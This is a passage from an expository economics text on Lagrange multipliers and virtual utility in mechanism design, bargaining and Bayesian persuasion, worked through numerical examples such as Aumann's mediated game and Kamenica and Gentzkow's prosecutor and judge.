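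Ironing selects γ = 4/35, the only price at which values 1 and 2 have the same virtual value, 1/7. This γ equals the height of the bump that the tight string cuts off, 0.2 − 0.6/7. The equality of virtual values matters when the seller must choose between buyers. For two such buyers with the same γ, the last column gives the expectation of the higher virtual value, counted as zero when both are negative. Its minimum, 1.60, occurs only at γ = 4/35, and an auction that treats values 1 and 2 alike raises exactly this amount. At any other γ in the table, pointwise maximisation favours one of these values over the other, and the bound on revenue is too high.

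Finding the correct multipliers therefore doesn't require a regular distribution. A seller who solves for the multipliers on all six truth-telling constraints gets the right bound for either of these buyers. Regularity only justifies the guess that the multipliers are zero on the four constraints that aren't adjacent and downward. Under regularity, the virtual values computed from this guess rise with the true values, so pointwise maximisation satisfies those four constraints as well.

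## What the transformed problem delivers and how to read it

With the right multipliers, the priced problem gave the correct revenue for both the regular and the irregular buyer. A designer also needs a plan, and would like the following to be true:

- The priced problem has the same optimal value as the original one.
- Every plan that solves the original problem also solves the priced problem.
- Every plan that solves the priced problem satisfies the incentive constraints.

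Under strong duality, the original problem and the priced problem have the same optimal value at the best prices. Any optimal plan for the original problem also solves the priced problem. Such a plan satisfies the constraints, so pricing them can't lower its value, and that value can't exceed the priced optimum. But a plan that solves the priced problem may still violate the incentive constraints. For example, paying the good seller $50 a unit for the entire stock maximised total virtual utility but gave the bad seller a reason to lie.

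### A game with a three-way tie

The problem is easiest to see in a game from Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, based on one by Robert Aumann. Two players each choose x or y, and neither has private information. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 chooses x | Player 2 chooses y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses x | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses y | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

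The outcome (4, 4) has the highest total, but the players can't sustain it because either could get 5 by switching. They could instead toss a coin to choose between (5, 1) and (1, 5), which gives each player 3 on average. Neither would want to deviate after seeing how the coin landed.

A mediator can do better by telling each player only their own action. Suppose the mediator picks the outcome with payoffs (5, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 5) with equal probability. If player 1 is told to choose y, player 2 is equally likely to have been told x or y. Obeying gives player 1 an average of ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5, and switching to x gives ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5. Player 2 faces the same comparison when told to choose x. A player who gets the other instruction knows what the opponent will do and strictly prefers to obey. Each player's average payoff is 10/3, or about 3.33.

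No plan that the players will obey has a higher total. Obedience requires (5, 1) and (1, 5) each to be at least as likely as (4, 4), so the probability b of (4, 4) is at most 1/3. The total is at most 6 + 2b, and therefore at most 20/3.

We can get the same answer using a shadow price β. From the players' total payoff, we subtract β times the amount player 1 would gain by choosing x when told y, and β times the amount player 2 would gain by choosing y when told x. At (4, 4), each player would gain 1 by disobeying, so the virtual total is 8 − 2β. At (5, 1) and (1, 5), one player would lose 1 by making one of these deviations, so the virtual total is 6 + β. At (0, 0), the total stays at zero.

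| Price β | Virtual total of (4, 4) | Virtual total of (5, 1) and (1, 5) | Value of the priced problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 22/3 | 19/3 | 22/3 |
| 2/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

At the best multiplier, 2/3, the transformed problem has the same optimal value as the original. But all three outcomes tie, so any lottery over them solves the transformed problem, including (4, 4) for certain.

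| Plan | Real total | Added by pricing obedience | Virtual total | Do the players obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 8 | −4/3 | 20/3 | no |
| Coin toss between (5, 1) and (1, 5) | 6 | 2/3 | 20/3 | yes |
| Each of the three with probability 1/3 | 20/3 | 0 | 20/3 | yes |

Complementary slackness breaks the tie by requiring both constraints with positive multipliers to hold with equality, so the three outcomes must be equally likely. The players would obey the coin toss, but it fails this requirement because it leaves both constraints slack.

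Adjusting the price can't remove the tie without losing the optimal plan. At prices below 2/3, the solution to the priced problem is (4, 4), and at prices above 2/3 the two lopsided outcomes are best. A lottery's virtual total is the average of its outcomes' totals, so a lottery can be best only if all its outcomes have the same virtual total. A tie is therefore unavoidable whenever the optimal plan has to randomise.

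If strong duality holds, an optimal plan exists, and the priced problem has only one solution, then that solution is the optimal plan and satisfies the constraints. When the money condition removes payments from total virtual utility, however, plans that differ only in payments tie, so payments have to be found separately. In a regular auction, for example, virtual values determine the winner, but the seller still has to get the payments from the envelope formula. Ties also arise in persuasion, where a sender may want to leave the receiver exactly indifferent.

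### When the best prices exist

If the designer's problem is a finite linear programme with a feasible plan and a finite optimal value, then optimal prices exist and strong duality holds.

With infinitely many constraints, the best multipliers may not exist. Suppose a designer maximises x subject to x ≤ 1, x ≤ 1/2, x ≤ 1/3 and so on. The optimum is x = 0. Putting a multiplier of 1 on the constraint x ≤ 1/n gives a bound of 1/n, so the designer can bring the bound as close to zero as they like. But no choice of multipliers gives a bound of exactly zero, because every constraint allows some positive x.

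The standard guarantee for infinite problems requires a plan that satisfies all the constraints by a common margin, and it may also require a more general kind of price. In the example, x = −1 satisfies every constraint by more than 1. The price that works applies to the limit of the slacks 1/n − x as n grows, rather than to any single constraint.

When values form a continuum, no mechanism satisfies every truth-telling constraint by a common positive margin. For two values v > v′, the slacks in the two constraints between them add up to (v − v′)·(q(v) − q(v′)). This sum is at most v − v′, so it shrinks to zero as the values approach each other. The standard guarantee that multipliers exist requires a common margin, so it doesn't apply here. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* avoids the difficulty by using the envelope formula instead of multipliers. Persuasion with infinitely many states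 needs its own duality conditions.

### Is it worth finding the multipliers?

For finite problems, finding the multipliers is broadly as hard as solving the original problem. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, writes out the linear programme that determines the best prices, with an unknown price for every truth-telling constraint. Standard methods for solving either this programme or the original also solve the other, so a designer who only wants a numerical answer may as well solve the original.

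The multipliers are more useful when the problem's structure gives a formula for them. Salamanca (2018) notes in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* that Myerson calls the money condition a set of "hydraulic equations". We can picture the types as junctions in a network of pipes. Each type's probability flows in at its junction, moves along pipes to the types it is tempted to imitate, and flows out at types whose payoffs the designer gives weight. For a regular buyer, a single line of pipes runs from the highest value to the lowest, so the flow at any point is the total probability above it, and we can find the virtual values without solving a linear programme. If the pipes branch or form loops, the probabilities alone no longer determine the flows.

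Multipliers also make an answer easy to check. For the mediator with an eager or reluctant buyer and seller, the full problem has eight variables, a probability of trade and a price for each of the four combinations of types. Myerson's Nobel lecture considers only plans that treat the two sides alike, then states that its three plans remain efficient without this restriction. The earlier multipliers of 1/8 prove this, because they show that no honest plan, symmetric or not, can have a total weighted payoff above 25, and all three plans reach 25. The same proof works even if the plans were found by trial and error.

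Prices can bound how far a plan is from optimal. Suppose the mediator ignores the seller's report and offers the item to the buyer for $90. An eager seller expects $45 and a reluctant one $5, while an eager buyer expects $10 and a reluctant one nothing. With the same weights as before, 3/8 for eager types and 5/8 for reluctant ones, the plan is worth 23.75. The bound of 25 means that no honest plan can improve on this by more than about 5%. In the two-player game, even a rough price of 1/3 gives an upper bound of 22/3 on the total from any plan the players will obey. Any non-negative prices give a valid bound, but if they are poorly chosen, the bound may be loose or even infinite.

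### Do people act on virtual preferences?

The theorem on incentive efficiency suggests a stronger idea, which Myerson called the "virtual utility hypothesis" in 1984. As Salamanca describes it, incentive constraints force each person to act as if they were maximising their virtual utility instead of their real utility.

A reluctant seller values the item at $80 and an eager buyer values it at $100, so they would gain $20 from trading. Yet in the mediator's three efficient plans they trade with probability 5/6, 5/8 or 1/2. This might puzzle an observer who knew nothing about incentive constraints, because two people who always maximise their joint gain can leave trade to chance only when that gain is zero. The buyer's virtual value is $100, because no type wants to pass for an eager buyer. The observer would therefore conclude that the seller needs $100 to part with the item, which is the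 virtual reservation price from the earlier formula.

Myerson's lecture suggests why real bargainers might behave this way. Suppose the mediator recommends no trade, and the seller then proposes a price of $90. The buyer could take this offer as a sign that the seller is eager and will soon lower the price further. A reluctant seller who wants to avoid this impression has to let the deal fail, much as a seller who really needed $100 would.

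However, the hypothesis describes what the buyer and seller choose jointly and doesn't predict what each would accept alone. In the plan with a 5/6 chance of trade, the reluctant seller sells at $80, which a person who truly needed $100 would refuse. The seller's virtual loss of $20 equals the buyer's virtual gain, so the pair's total is zero whether they trade or not. Acting alone on virtual payoffs could even make matters worse. In the two-player game, player 1's real gain from abandoning (4, 4) for (5, 1) is 1, but at the optimal multiplier the virtual gain is 1.67, from 3.33 to 5.

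The hypothesis also assumes that people have reached an efficient arrangement, which they may not have. If the mediator uses the split-the-difference plan, there is an equilibrium in which every eager trader claims to be reluctant with probability 0.6. Two eager traders then both lie, and so fail to trade, 36% of the time, although their virtual gain from trading is $100. An eager trader expects $18 and a reluctant one $2, while the efficient plan with a 1/2 chance of trade would give them $25 and $5. By the theorem, no positive weights and non-negative multipliers on the incentive constraints can make this equilibrium both maximize total virtual utility and satisfy complementary slackness.

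Virtual preferences are also too changeable to be part of someone's psychology. The seller of a good-quality product had a true reservation price of $40 in every version of that example, but the virtual reservation price was $50 in Myerson's plan and $120 when the buyer designed the contract. The seller's tastes and information stayed the same, and only the weights on the two types changed. Virtual values are not always unique either. For the single irregular buyer, a range of multipliers on the upward constraint gave the same optimal revenue but different virtual values. It is safer to treat virtual utility as part of the designer's calculations. People follow the plan because their real payoffs make it worthwhile.

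### Comparing gains in bargaining

Virtual utility also helps decide what counts as a fair bargain, since people's utilities have no common unit. Suppose Ann and Bob can reach an agreement worth 4 to Ann and nothing to Bob, one worth nothing to Ann and 1 to Bob, or any lottery between the two. Ann then loses four units of utility for each unit Bob gains. If they could transfer utility at this rate and divided the total equally, Ann would get 2 and Bob ½. A fair coin toss between the two agreements gives them the same expected utilities without any transfer. Game theorists use this method, known as fictitious transfers, to extend solutions for games with transferable utility to games without it. Myerson (1990) examines the method's history.

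With private information, each type needs its own exchange rate, and giving more to one type may tempt another to imitate it. Virtual scales account for both by combining the weights on types with the multipliers on their incentive constraints. Dividing total virtual utility equally selected the mediator's plan in which an eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 1/2 and the reluctant one gets the whole gain.

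Myerson also derives the bargaining solution from three axioms, without assuming virtual scales. Probability invariance requires the solution to stay the same when probabilities and utilities change together in a way that doesn't affect anyone's decisions. The extension axiom is a version of John Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the solution. Under the random-dictatorship axiom, tossing a coin to choose who dictates the terms is a solution if the coin toss is efficient and each player would have a clear best plan as dictator.

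The mediator's example fits the last axiom. Whether eager or reluctant, a seller who could dictate the terms would demand $100, and a buyer who could dictate them would offer $0. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes this take-it-or-leave-it offer. Two eager traders always trade, at an average price of $50. An eager buyer and a reluctant seller trade at $100 if the seller wins the toss, and otherwise don't trade. An eager seller and a reluctant buyer trade at $0 if the buyer wins, and otherwise don't trade. Equal division of virtual utility selects this same plan.

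The coin toss has another advantage over the plan that trades most often. Myerson points out that the plan with a 5/6 chance of trade works only if the traders report separately. An eager seller who learned that the buyer had reported being eager would get $50 by being honest and 5/6·80, or about $67, by claiming to be reluctant. Under the coin toss, both reports give this seller $50.

*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) reaches the same solution from a two-stage model of negotiation, in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out their agreement. Under mild conditions, every efficient limit belongs to Myerson's solution as the frictions in bargaining vanish. This result supports his way of weighting different types. It is less informative about the part of virtual utility that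 comes from the temptation to lie, because people can't gain from a lie that others will check.

### Three or more bargainers

With more than two people, fairness also depends on what smaller groups could do on their own. The Shapley value, a standard solution when people can transfer utility, gives each person their average contribution to the groups they might join. Alvin Roth showed in 1980 that using it with fictitious transfers can hide what a group can actually offer its members. In a version of his game, A and B can get 50 each by working together. If C works with either of them, C gets 80 and the partner gets 20. The three together can only choose one of these pairings or a lottery over them. Every pair produces a total of 100, so at equal rates of exchange the Shapley value gives everyone 33.3, even though A and B could get 50 each without C.

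Salamanca constructs a three-player game in which Myerson's extension of the Shapley value has a similar problem. The two uninformed players can avoid being misled by ignoring the informed player and making a fair and efficient agreement with each other, but Myerson's solution still gives the informed player a considerable payoff.

The problem arises because Myerson's solution requires an equitable division only within the full group, so smaller groups can threaten to do things that their own members would find unfair. Salamanca's alternative also uses virtual utility, but it requires every group's threat to be equitable. It extends an older solution by John Harsanyi, which Hart notes in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* had received much less attention than Shapley's. Harsanyi's solution gives a more appealing outcome in Roth's game. Because of the stricter requirement, Salamanca's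 solution doesn't always exist. Salamanca proves that each type's expected payoff is the same under both his solution and Myerson's when people can pay each other and no group's payoffs depend on what outsiders do.

### Breakaway groups and the core

An agreement is stable, or "in the core", if no group could make all its members better off by breaking away. *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information* (Myerson, 2007) extends this test to people with private information. In this version, a mediator organises the breakaway after people have learned their types. The mediator uses a plan that makes honesty worthwhile and may choose the group's members at random.

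Random membership leads to utility scales, as a small example shows. Suppose one possible breakaway would give A a gain of 3 and B a loss of 1, and another would do the reverse. Neither benefits both, but a coin toss between the two gives each an expected gain of 1. With a weight of 1 on each of A and B, both breakaways have a total gain of 2, so the threat shows up in the weighted total. In general, if there are finitely many possible breakaways, no lottery over them benefits everyone exactly when there are non-negative weights, not all zero, at which no breakaway has a positive weighted total. When types are private, the mediator's plan must also satisfy truth-telling constraints. Weighting these constraints with multipliers and adding them to the weighted payoffs turns those payoffs into virtual utilities.

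Myerson proves that a core of this kind is never empty if types are independent, people can make side payments, and the game is balanced, a condition that limits how much smaller groups can achieve. Keeping people from joining a breakaway group may require offering severance payments.

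## Persuasion by a sender who can commit

The designers so far have mostly influenced people's behaviour by changing who wins, who pays, or whether a trade goes ahead. A sender can change only what another person, the receiver, knows. The receiver can ignore any advice, so the sender faces obedience constraints. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much a sender can gain when the receiver is rational and knows that the sender chose the information to influence them.

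In this model, neither the sender nor the receiver initially knows the state of the world, and they share a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible states. The sender chooses a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees which signal the sender chose, gets a message, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior belief. The receiver then takes their best action given that posterior, breaking ties in the sender's favour.

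The sender can choose an uninformative signal, but can't hide or alter the message that results. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this kind of commitment is realistic in some settings. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, drug companies register trials before running them, and schools decide in advance how coarse their grades will be. Where commitment is unrealistic, the model still gives an upper bound, because no other way of communicating with the same receiver gives the sender a higher expected payoff. (A later section considers a sender who could misreport.)

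### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a mistake, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time.

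The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it recommends conviction with probability G if the defendant is guilty and I if the defendant is innocent. Following this recommendation instead of acquitting gains the judge 1 when the defendant is guilty and loses 1 otherwise, so obedience requires

0.3·G − 0.7·I ≥ 0.

A recommendation to acquit also has an obedience constraint, but it is slack whenever this one holds, so its price is zero. Putting a price β on the constraint above and adding it to the probability of conviction gives

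0.3·(1 + β)·G + 0.7·(1 − β)·I.

Convicting therefore has a virtual payoff of 1 + β if the defendant is guilty and 1 − β if innocent. Acquitting has a virtual payoff of zero. The prosecutor can now choose the better verdict separately in each state.

| Price β | Virtual payoff from convicting the guilty | Virtual payoff from convicting the innocent | Value of the priced problem |
|---|---|---|---|
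| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.9 |

The tightest bound comes from setting the multiplier on the obedience constraint to 1, and it implies that no investigation can produce a conviction more than 60% of the time. At this multiplier, convicting has a higher virtual utility than acquitting if the defendant is guilty, and the two verdicts tie if the defendant is innocent. Any plan that convicts every guilty defendant therefore has a virtual value of 0.6, however many innocent defendants it convicts. If it convicts none of them, its true value is 0.3 and the slack in the constraint adds another 0.3. If it convicts all of them, its true value is 1 and the violation of the constraint subtracts 0.4.

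Complementary slackness requires the constraint to hold with equality, which breaks the tie and gives I = 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The best investigation recommends convicting every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent. Half of those convicted are innocent, so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

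Two features of this plan hold more generally, and in the example both follow from the multipliers. The judge is certain of innocence when acquitting, because convicting the guilty has a strictly positive virtual payoff and the plan therefore convicts all of them. The judge is indifferent when convicting, because the constraint that the judge be willing to convict has a positive multiplier and so holds with equality. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could get a few more innocent defendants convicted.

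### Beliefs that average to the prior

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the problem by choosing the receiver's beliefs directly. Each message leads to a posterior, so a signal produces a lottery over posteriors. Bayes plausibility requires that the posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. In the example, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior of 0.3.

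Every signal satisfies this requirement, and any lottery over posteriors that satisfies it comes from some signal. To construct the signal, send the message for posterior μ in state ω with probability

(probability of μ) × (probability of ω under μ) / (prior probability of ω).

For the belief of 0.5 and an innocent defendant, this is 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7, as before.

The sender's payoff depends only on the posterior, since the posterior determines the action. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 at beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. A lottery over two beliefs gives an expected payoff on the straight line between the two corresponding points of this graph. The best payoff at each prior is therefore the value of the concavification, the lowest concave function on or above the graph. Here it equals 2μ for beliefs μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so the best payoff at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

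The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the concavification is above the original payoff at the prior. Revealing nothing is best if the payoff is concave in beliefs, and revealing everything is best if it is convex. Most cases are in between. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains in these cases if the receiver strictly prefers the default action by some margin and there is some belief the sender would rather share than have the receiver take that action. The sender can then use a signal that sometimes gives good news strong enough to change the action, and otherwise gives bad news too weak to change it.

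### Prices for states

The prosecutor's problem has a second set of prices. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, leave the receiver's response inside the payoff function and price Bayes plausibility instead. Let V(μ) be the sender's payoff at posterior μ. Their problem is to find a price P(ω) for each state that minimises

Σ P(ω)·(prior probability of ω),

subject to Σ P(ω)·μ(ω) ≥ V(μ) for every belief μ.

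They compare the sender to a producer. The states are raw materials, the prior is the producer's stock, and each posterior μ is a production process that uses the states in proportions μ and earns V(μ). A wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible, but must offer prices high enough that no process earns more than the producer would get by selling the materials it uses.

For the prosecutor, the optimal dual variables are 2 for guilt and 0 for innocence. Weighting them by the prior probabilities gives 0.3·2 + 0.7·0 = 0.6. Weighting them by a belief that assigns probability μ to guilt gives 2μ, which is at least the prosecutor's payoff at every belief and equals it only at μ = 0 and μ = 0.5. By complementary slackness, an optimal signal can produce only these two posteriors.

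The prices 2 and 0 are also the highest virtual payoffs in the two states when β = 1. More generally, for any non-negative prices on obedience, setting each state's price equal to its highest virtual payoff satisfies the wholesaler's constraints. At a belief μ, the receiver takes an action that is at least as good for them as any alternative, so the obedience terms for that action average to at least zero and its average virtual payoff is at least V(μ). Each state's price is at least the action's virtual payoff in that state, so the average price at μ is also at least V(μ), as the constraints require.

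Each row of the earlier table gives a straight line that lies on or above the prosecutor's payoff. At β = 0.5, the line rises from 0.5 at certain innocence to 1.5 at certain guilt, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.8. At β = 1, the line is 2μ, which touches the concavification at the prior. Finding the best obedience price is the same as finding the line that is lowest at the prior.

The prices are the same for every prior strictly between 0 and 0.5, so raising the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the probability of conviction by 0.02. Above 0.5, the judge convicts without persuasion and both states have a price of 1. At 0.5, the concavification has a kink and any β from 0 to 1 is a best price.

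Dworczak and Kolotilin show that the two problems always have the same value, but that the best prices may not exist. They exist if and only if some continuous linear function, which plays the role of the straight line here, touches the concavification at the prior and never falls below it. Such a function always exists if there are finitely many states and each has positive prior probability. It may not exist if the concavification becomes infinitely steep at the prior, as √x does at x = 0. With infinitely many states, every prior is on the edge of the set of beliefs in the relevant sense, so this problem can arise at any prior. Prices still exist if the sender's payoff is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in belief. The prosecutor's payoff isn't Lipschitz continuous, because it jumps at 0.5, but prices exist in that example because there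 are only two states.

Prices also help when the receiver cares only about the average of the state. Economists have made the most progress on this case, according to *Persuasion and Matching* (2025). Concavifying the payoff as a function of this average can give too high a value. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver's action equals the expected state, and the sender's payoff is the square of the action. Concavifying over the average gives a value of 1 at every prior, which is correct only if the state is never 0. If the three states are equally likely, full disclosure is optimal and gives an expected payoff of 2/3. Dworczak and Kolotilin's method finds the correct value by considering convex price functions that are never below the payoff and choosing the one with the lowest expected value under the prior. Here that function is the square itself,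 whose expected value is 2/3.

### Adding constraints

A sender may face further requirements, such as keeping an audience or protecting someone's privacy. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Constrained Information Design*, study constraints of the form "the average of g(μ) over the posteriors must be at least γ". The natural approach is to multiply g by a multiplier t, add it to the sender's payoff, and concavify the sum. With the best multiplier, this gives the right value, but when plans tie, it can again select the wrong one.

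In one example, two states are equally likely. The sender gets 0 if the receiver's belief in one of them is below 1/3, m if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and 1 if it is 2/3 or more. Suppose m is 0.25 and the sender must keep the belief between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive, at least 90% of the time. The best multiplier on this constraint is then t = 0.5, and three signals tie.

| Posteriors and their probabilities | Sender's payoff | Chance of a belief in the middle range | Priced value |
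|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (25%), 2/3 (75%) | 0.75 | 75% | 0.675 |
| 1/3 (50%), 2/3 (50%) | 0.625 | 100% | 0.675 |
| 0 (10%), 1/3 (30%), 2/3 (60%) | 0.675 | 90% | 0.675 |

The signal in the top row violates the constraint, and the one in the middle row leaves it slack. Only the signal with three posteriors meets the constraint with equality, and no signal with two posteriors can match its payoff without violating the constraint.

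With N states and no extra constraints, a sender never needs more than N posteriors. Doval and Skreta show that with K constraints, the sender may need up to N + K. Each constraint adds a dimension to the space in which the sender takes the hull, which may require another posterior. Constraints that don't bind don't increase the number needed.

Another of their examples has two constraints, and the optimal policy needs four posteriors. A news platform wants its readers to learn whether the left or the right has the facts on its side, and the two are equally likely. Left-leaning readers get utility 0.4 from the news as long as their belief that the right has the facts is at most 0.6, but their utility falls to zero as this belief approaches 1. The utility of right-leaning readers is the mirror image. If each group needs an average utility of at least 0.3 to keep reading, the best policy produces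 beliefs of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, each a quarter of the time, so the news reveals the truth half the time and only hints at it otherwise.

The bound on the number of posteriors is sometimes higher than necessary. Doval and Skreta return to the prosecutor example, but give the judge a second source of information and time to use only one of the two. Suppose the second source would lead to the right verdict 80% of the time. The prosecutor's original investigation achieves only 70%, so the judge would ignore it. Under the prosecutor's best investigation now, the judge convicts all guilty defendants and two in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts half the time, believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.6, and is right 80% of the time. Two posteriors are enough, although the bound allows three, because all beliefs that lead to the same verdict can be merged without changing either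 side's average payoff.

The judge now strictly prefers to convict when told to, so the multiplier on the obedience constraint falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier on the requirement to match the judge's own source is 1, meaning that each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the conviction rate by one percentage point.

Doval and Skreta also give conditions under which the lowest priced value equals the constrained optimum. The two are equal if the prior and the required levels are strictly inside the set for which some signal meets the constraints. They are also equal anywhere in that set if the sender's payoff and the functions in the inequality constraints take the higher value wherever they jump, and the functions in any equality constraints don't jump. Breaking ties in the sender's favour ensures this for the payoff. A price that achieves the lowest value exists if some combination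 of payoff and constraint values that meets the requirements is in the interior of the set of combinations the sender can achieve. Zhong (2018), in *Information design possibility set*, develops a similar method that also covers objectives that depend nonlinearly on several averages.

### Paying for communication capacity

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) studies a sender who can communicate only a limited amount. A firm has many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve only if the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. The firm wants as many approvals as possible. With unlimited communication, it can get 4/7 (about 57%) of its projects approved.

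Suppose the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it describes half of the projects and ignores the rest, investors approve 2/7 of all projects. The firm does better by sending one message about each pair. It sends "yes" if both projects are good, sends "yes" with probability 1/6 if only one is good, and otherwise sends "no". After a "yes", each project in the pair is good with probability 7/8, so investors approve both. This happens with probability 1/3, so investors approve 1/3 of all projects. By linking more projects together, the firm can bring the approval rate as close as it likes to about 51.9%, but no higher.

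This limit comes from a constraint on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A belief that a project is good with probability p has entropy

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = ½ and zero when the receiver is certain. On average, messages can't reduce entropy by more than the capacity of the communication channel, which here is half a bit per project. Pricing this constraint adds t·H(p) to the sender's payoff, and the sender concavifies the sum. The multiplier t is the shadow price of capacity.

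A variant illustrates the shadow price and shows why an extra posterior can be needed. Suppose investors choose between two ventures, exactly one of which is good, and the firm wants them to invest in either. The channel also garbles each yes-or-no message with probability 1/4, which leaves a capacity of about 0.189 bits per message. If the firm sends one message about a single choice, investors are never confident enough to invest. With many independent choices and one message for each, investors invest 29.8% of the time under the best plan with two posteriors. A plan with three posteriors, which leaves their belief that the first venture is good at 1/2 or moves it to 1/8 or 7/8, raises this to 41.3%. The shadow price is 1/(1 − H(7/8)), or about 2.19, so an extra 0.01 bits of capacity per choice would raise the chance of investment by about 2.2 percentage points.

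### Several receivers

With several receivers, each person's best action may depend on what the others know and do, so one shared posterior no longer describes the problem. Obedience constraints still apply, but there may be a huge number of them. *Information Design in Concave Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2022) simplifies them for games in which each player i chooses a number aᵢ and has a payoff uᵢ that is strictly concave in aᵢ. A player then obeys a recommendation exactly when a small change in either direction would bring no gain on average, so each recommendation requires only one equation instead of a comparison with every alternative action.

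Let λᵢ(aᵢ) be the price on that equation when the designer recommends aᵢ to player i. Since the constraint is an equation, its price can be positive or negative. If v is the designer's own payoff, the virtual payoff from actions a in state ω is

v(a, ω) − Σ λᵢ(aᵢ)·∂uᵢ(a, ω)/∂aᵢ,

with the sum running over the players.

Smolin and Yamashita interpret this as an imaginary contract between a principal and a single agent. The agent sees the state, controls everyone's actions, and chooses them to maximise the virtual payoff. The principal chooses the price functions λᵢ to minimise the agent's expected payoff. Under any contract, the agent's expected payoff is an upper bound on what the designer can achieve in the real game. If the agent is willing to choose the actions that the real players would choose under some information policy, that policy is optimal.

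Suppose two forecasters each try to predict a state with mean zero, and lose half the square of their error. The designer wants them to disagree and gets (a₁ − a₂)². Take the contract λᵢ(aᵢ) = −2aᵢ. The virtual payoff is

(a₁ − a₂)² + 2a₁(ω − a₁) + 2a₂(ω − a₂) = ω² − (a₁ + a₂ − ω)².

The agent gets at most ω², and gets exactly that whenever the two forecasts add up to the state. The designer's expected payoff therefore can't exceed the variance of the state. Telling one forecaster everything and the other nothing achieves this bound, because the forecasts are then ω and 0. If the state is normally distributed, the designer can also achieve it while treating the forecasters equally. Each forecast is then half the state plus or minus the same normal noise, whose variance is a quarter of the state's. The noise cancels in the sum, and both forecasters are willing to follow their recommendations.

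The agent is also willing to set both forecasts to ω/2, but real forecasters would not obey, because each could work out the state from the recommendation and would forecast ω instead. The designer still has to check obedience, but complementary slackness holds automatically because an obedience equation can't be slack.

This also makes such policies less sensitive to the prior. Under the same contract, informing only one forecaster is optimal for every distribution with mean zero. But the prosecutor's rule of convicting three innocent defendants in seven is optimal only when the prior is 0.3. At a prior of 0.2, the judge would ignore the recommendation. At 0.4, she would follow it, but the constraint would be slack, so the prosecutor could get more convictions.

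Smolin and Yamashita's method is to guess a solution and then look for a contract that proves it optimal. A designer who fails to find one learns little, because with a continuum of actions the principal's lowest bound might be above the designer's best payoff, or no contract might achieve that bound. In another of their examples, people invest in a project whose profitability rises with its quality and falls with total investment. Total profit is highest when one investor is fully informed and the rest are told nothing, however many investors there are. A later version, *Information design in smooth games*, applies the approach to games with continuously differentiable payoffs.

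### Two uses of a hull

Ironing and concavification both replace a curve with its hull, whose points represent mixtures of points on the original curve. The example of a buyer who values the good at 1, 2 or 3 illustrates ironing, and the example of the prosecutor and the judge illustrates concavification.

| | Ironing the revenue curve | Concavifying the prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Share of buyers served | Probability of guilt |
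| Point of interest | 40% | 0.3 |
| Value on the original curve | 0.8 | 0 |
| Best mixture | Price 3 with probability 6/7, price 1 with probability 1/7 | Belief 0.5 with probability 0.6, belief 0 with probability 0.4 |
| Value on the hull | 0.914 | 0.6 |
| Slope of the hull there | 1/7, the ironed virtual value | 2, the difference between the state prices |

A seller can usually choose where to be on the horizontal axis, and so can pick the highest point of the original curve, which the hull never exceeds. But the sender has to start from the prior, and gains from persuasion whenever the hull is above the curve there.

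Straight stretches of the hull also have different meanings. In ironing, they mark values that the seller should treat alike. In persuasion, they mark priors at which the sender can split the receiver's belief without loss. Where the hull is above the original curve, the sender must split the belief to reach it. In persuasion, the hull soon becomes hard to draw or compute as the number of states grows, because beliefs about N states need N − 1 dimensions, while buyers' ranks lie on a line however many values there are. This difficulty is one reason to look for prices instead.

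### What plays the part of regularity

Regularity ensures that a seller who maximises virtual surplus pointwise will satisfy the constraints left out of the calculation. Concavification works without such a condition, and the best prices exist without one when there are finitely many states. A sender needs a similar condition, the absence of ties, only to read the plan directly from the virtual payoffs.

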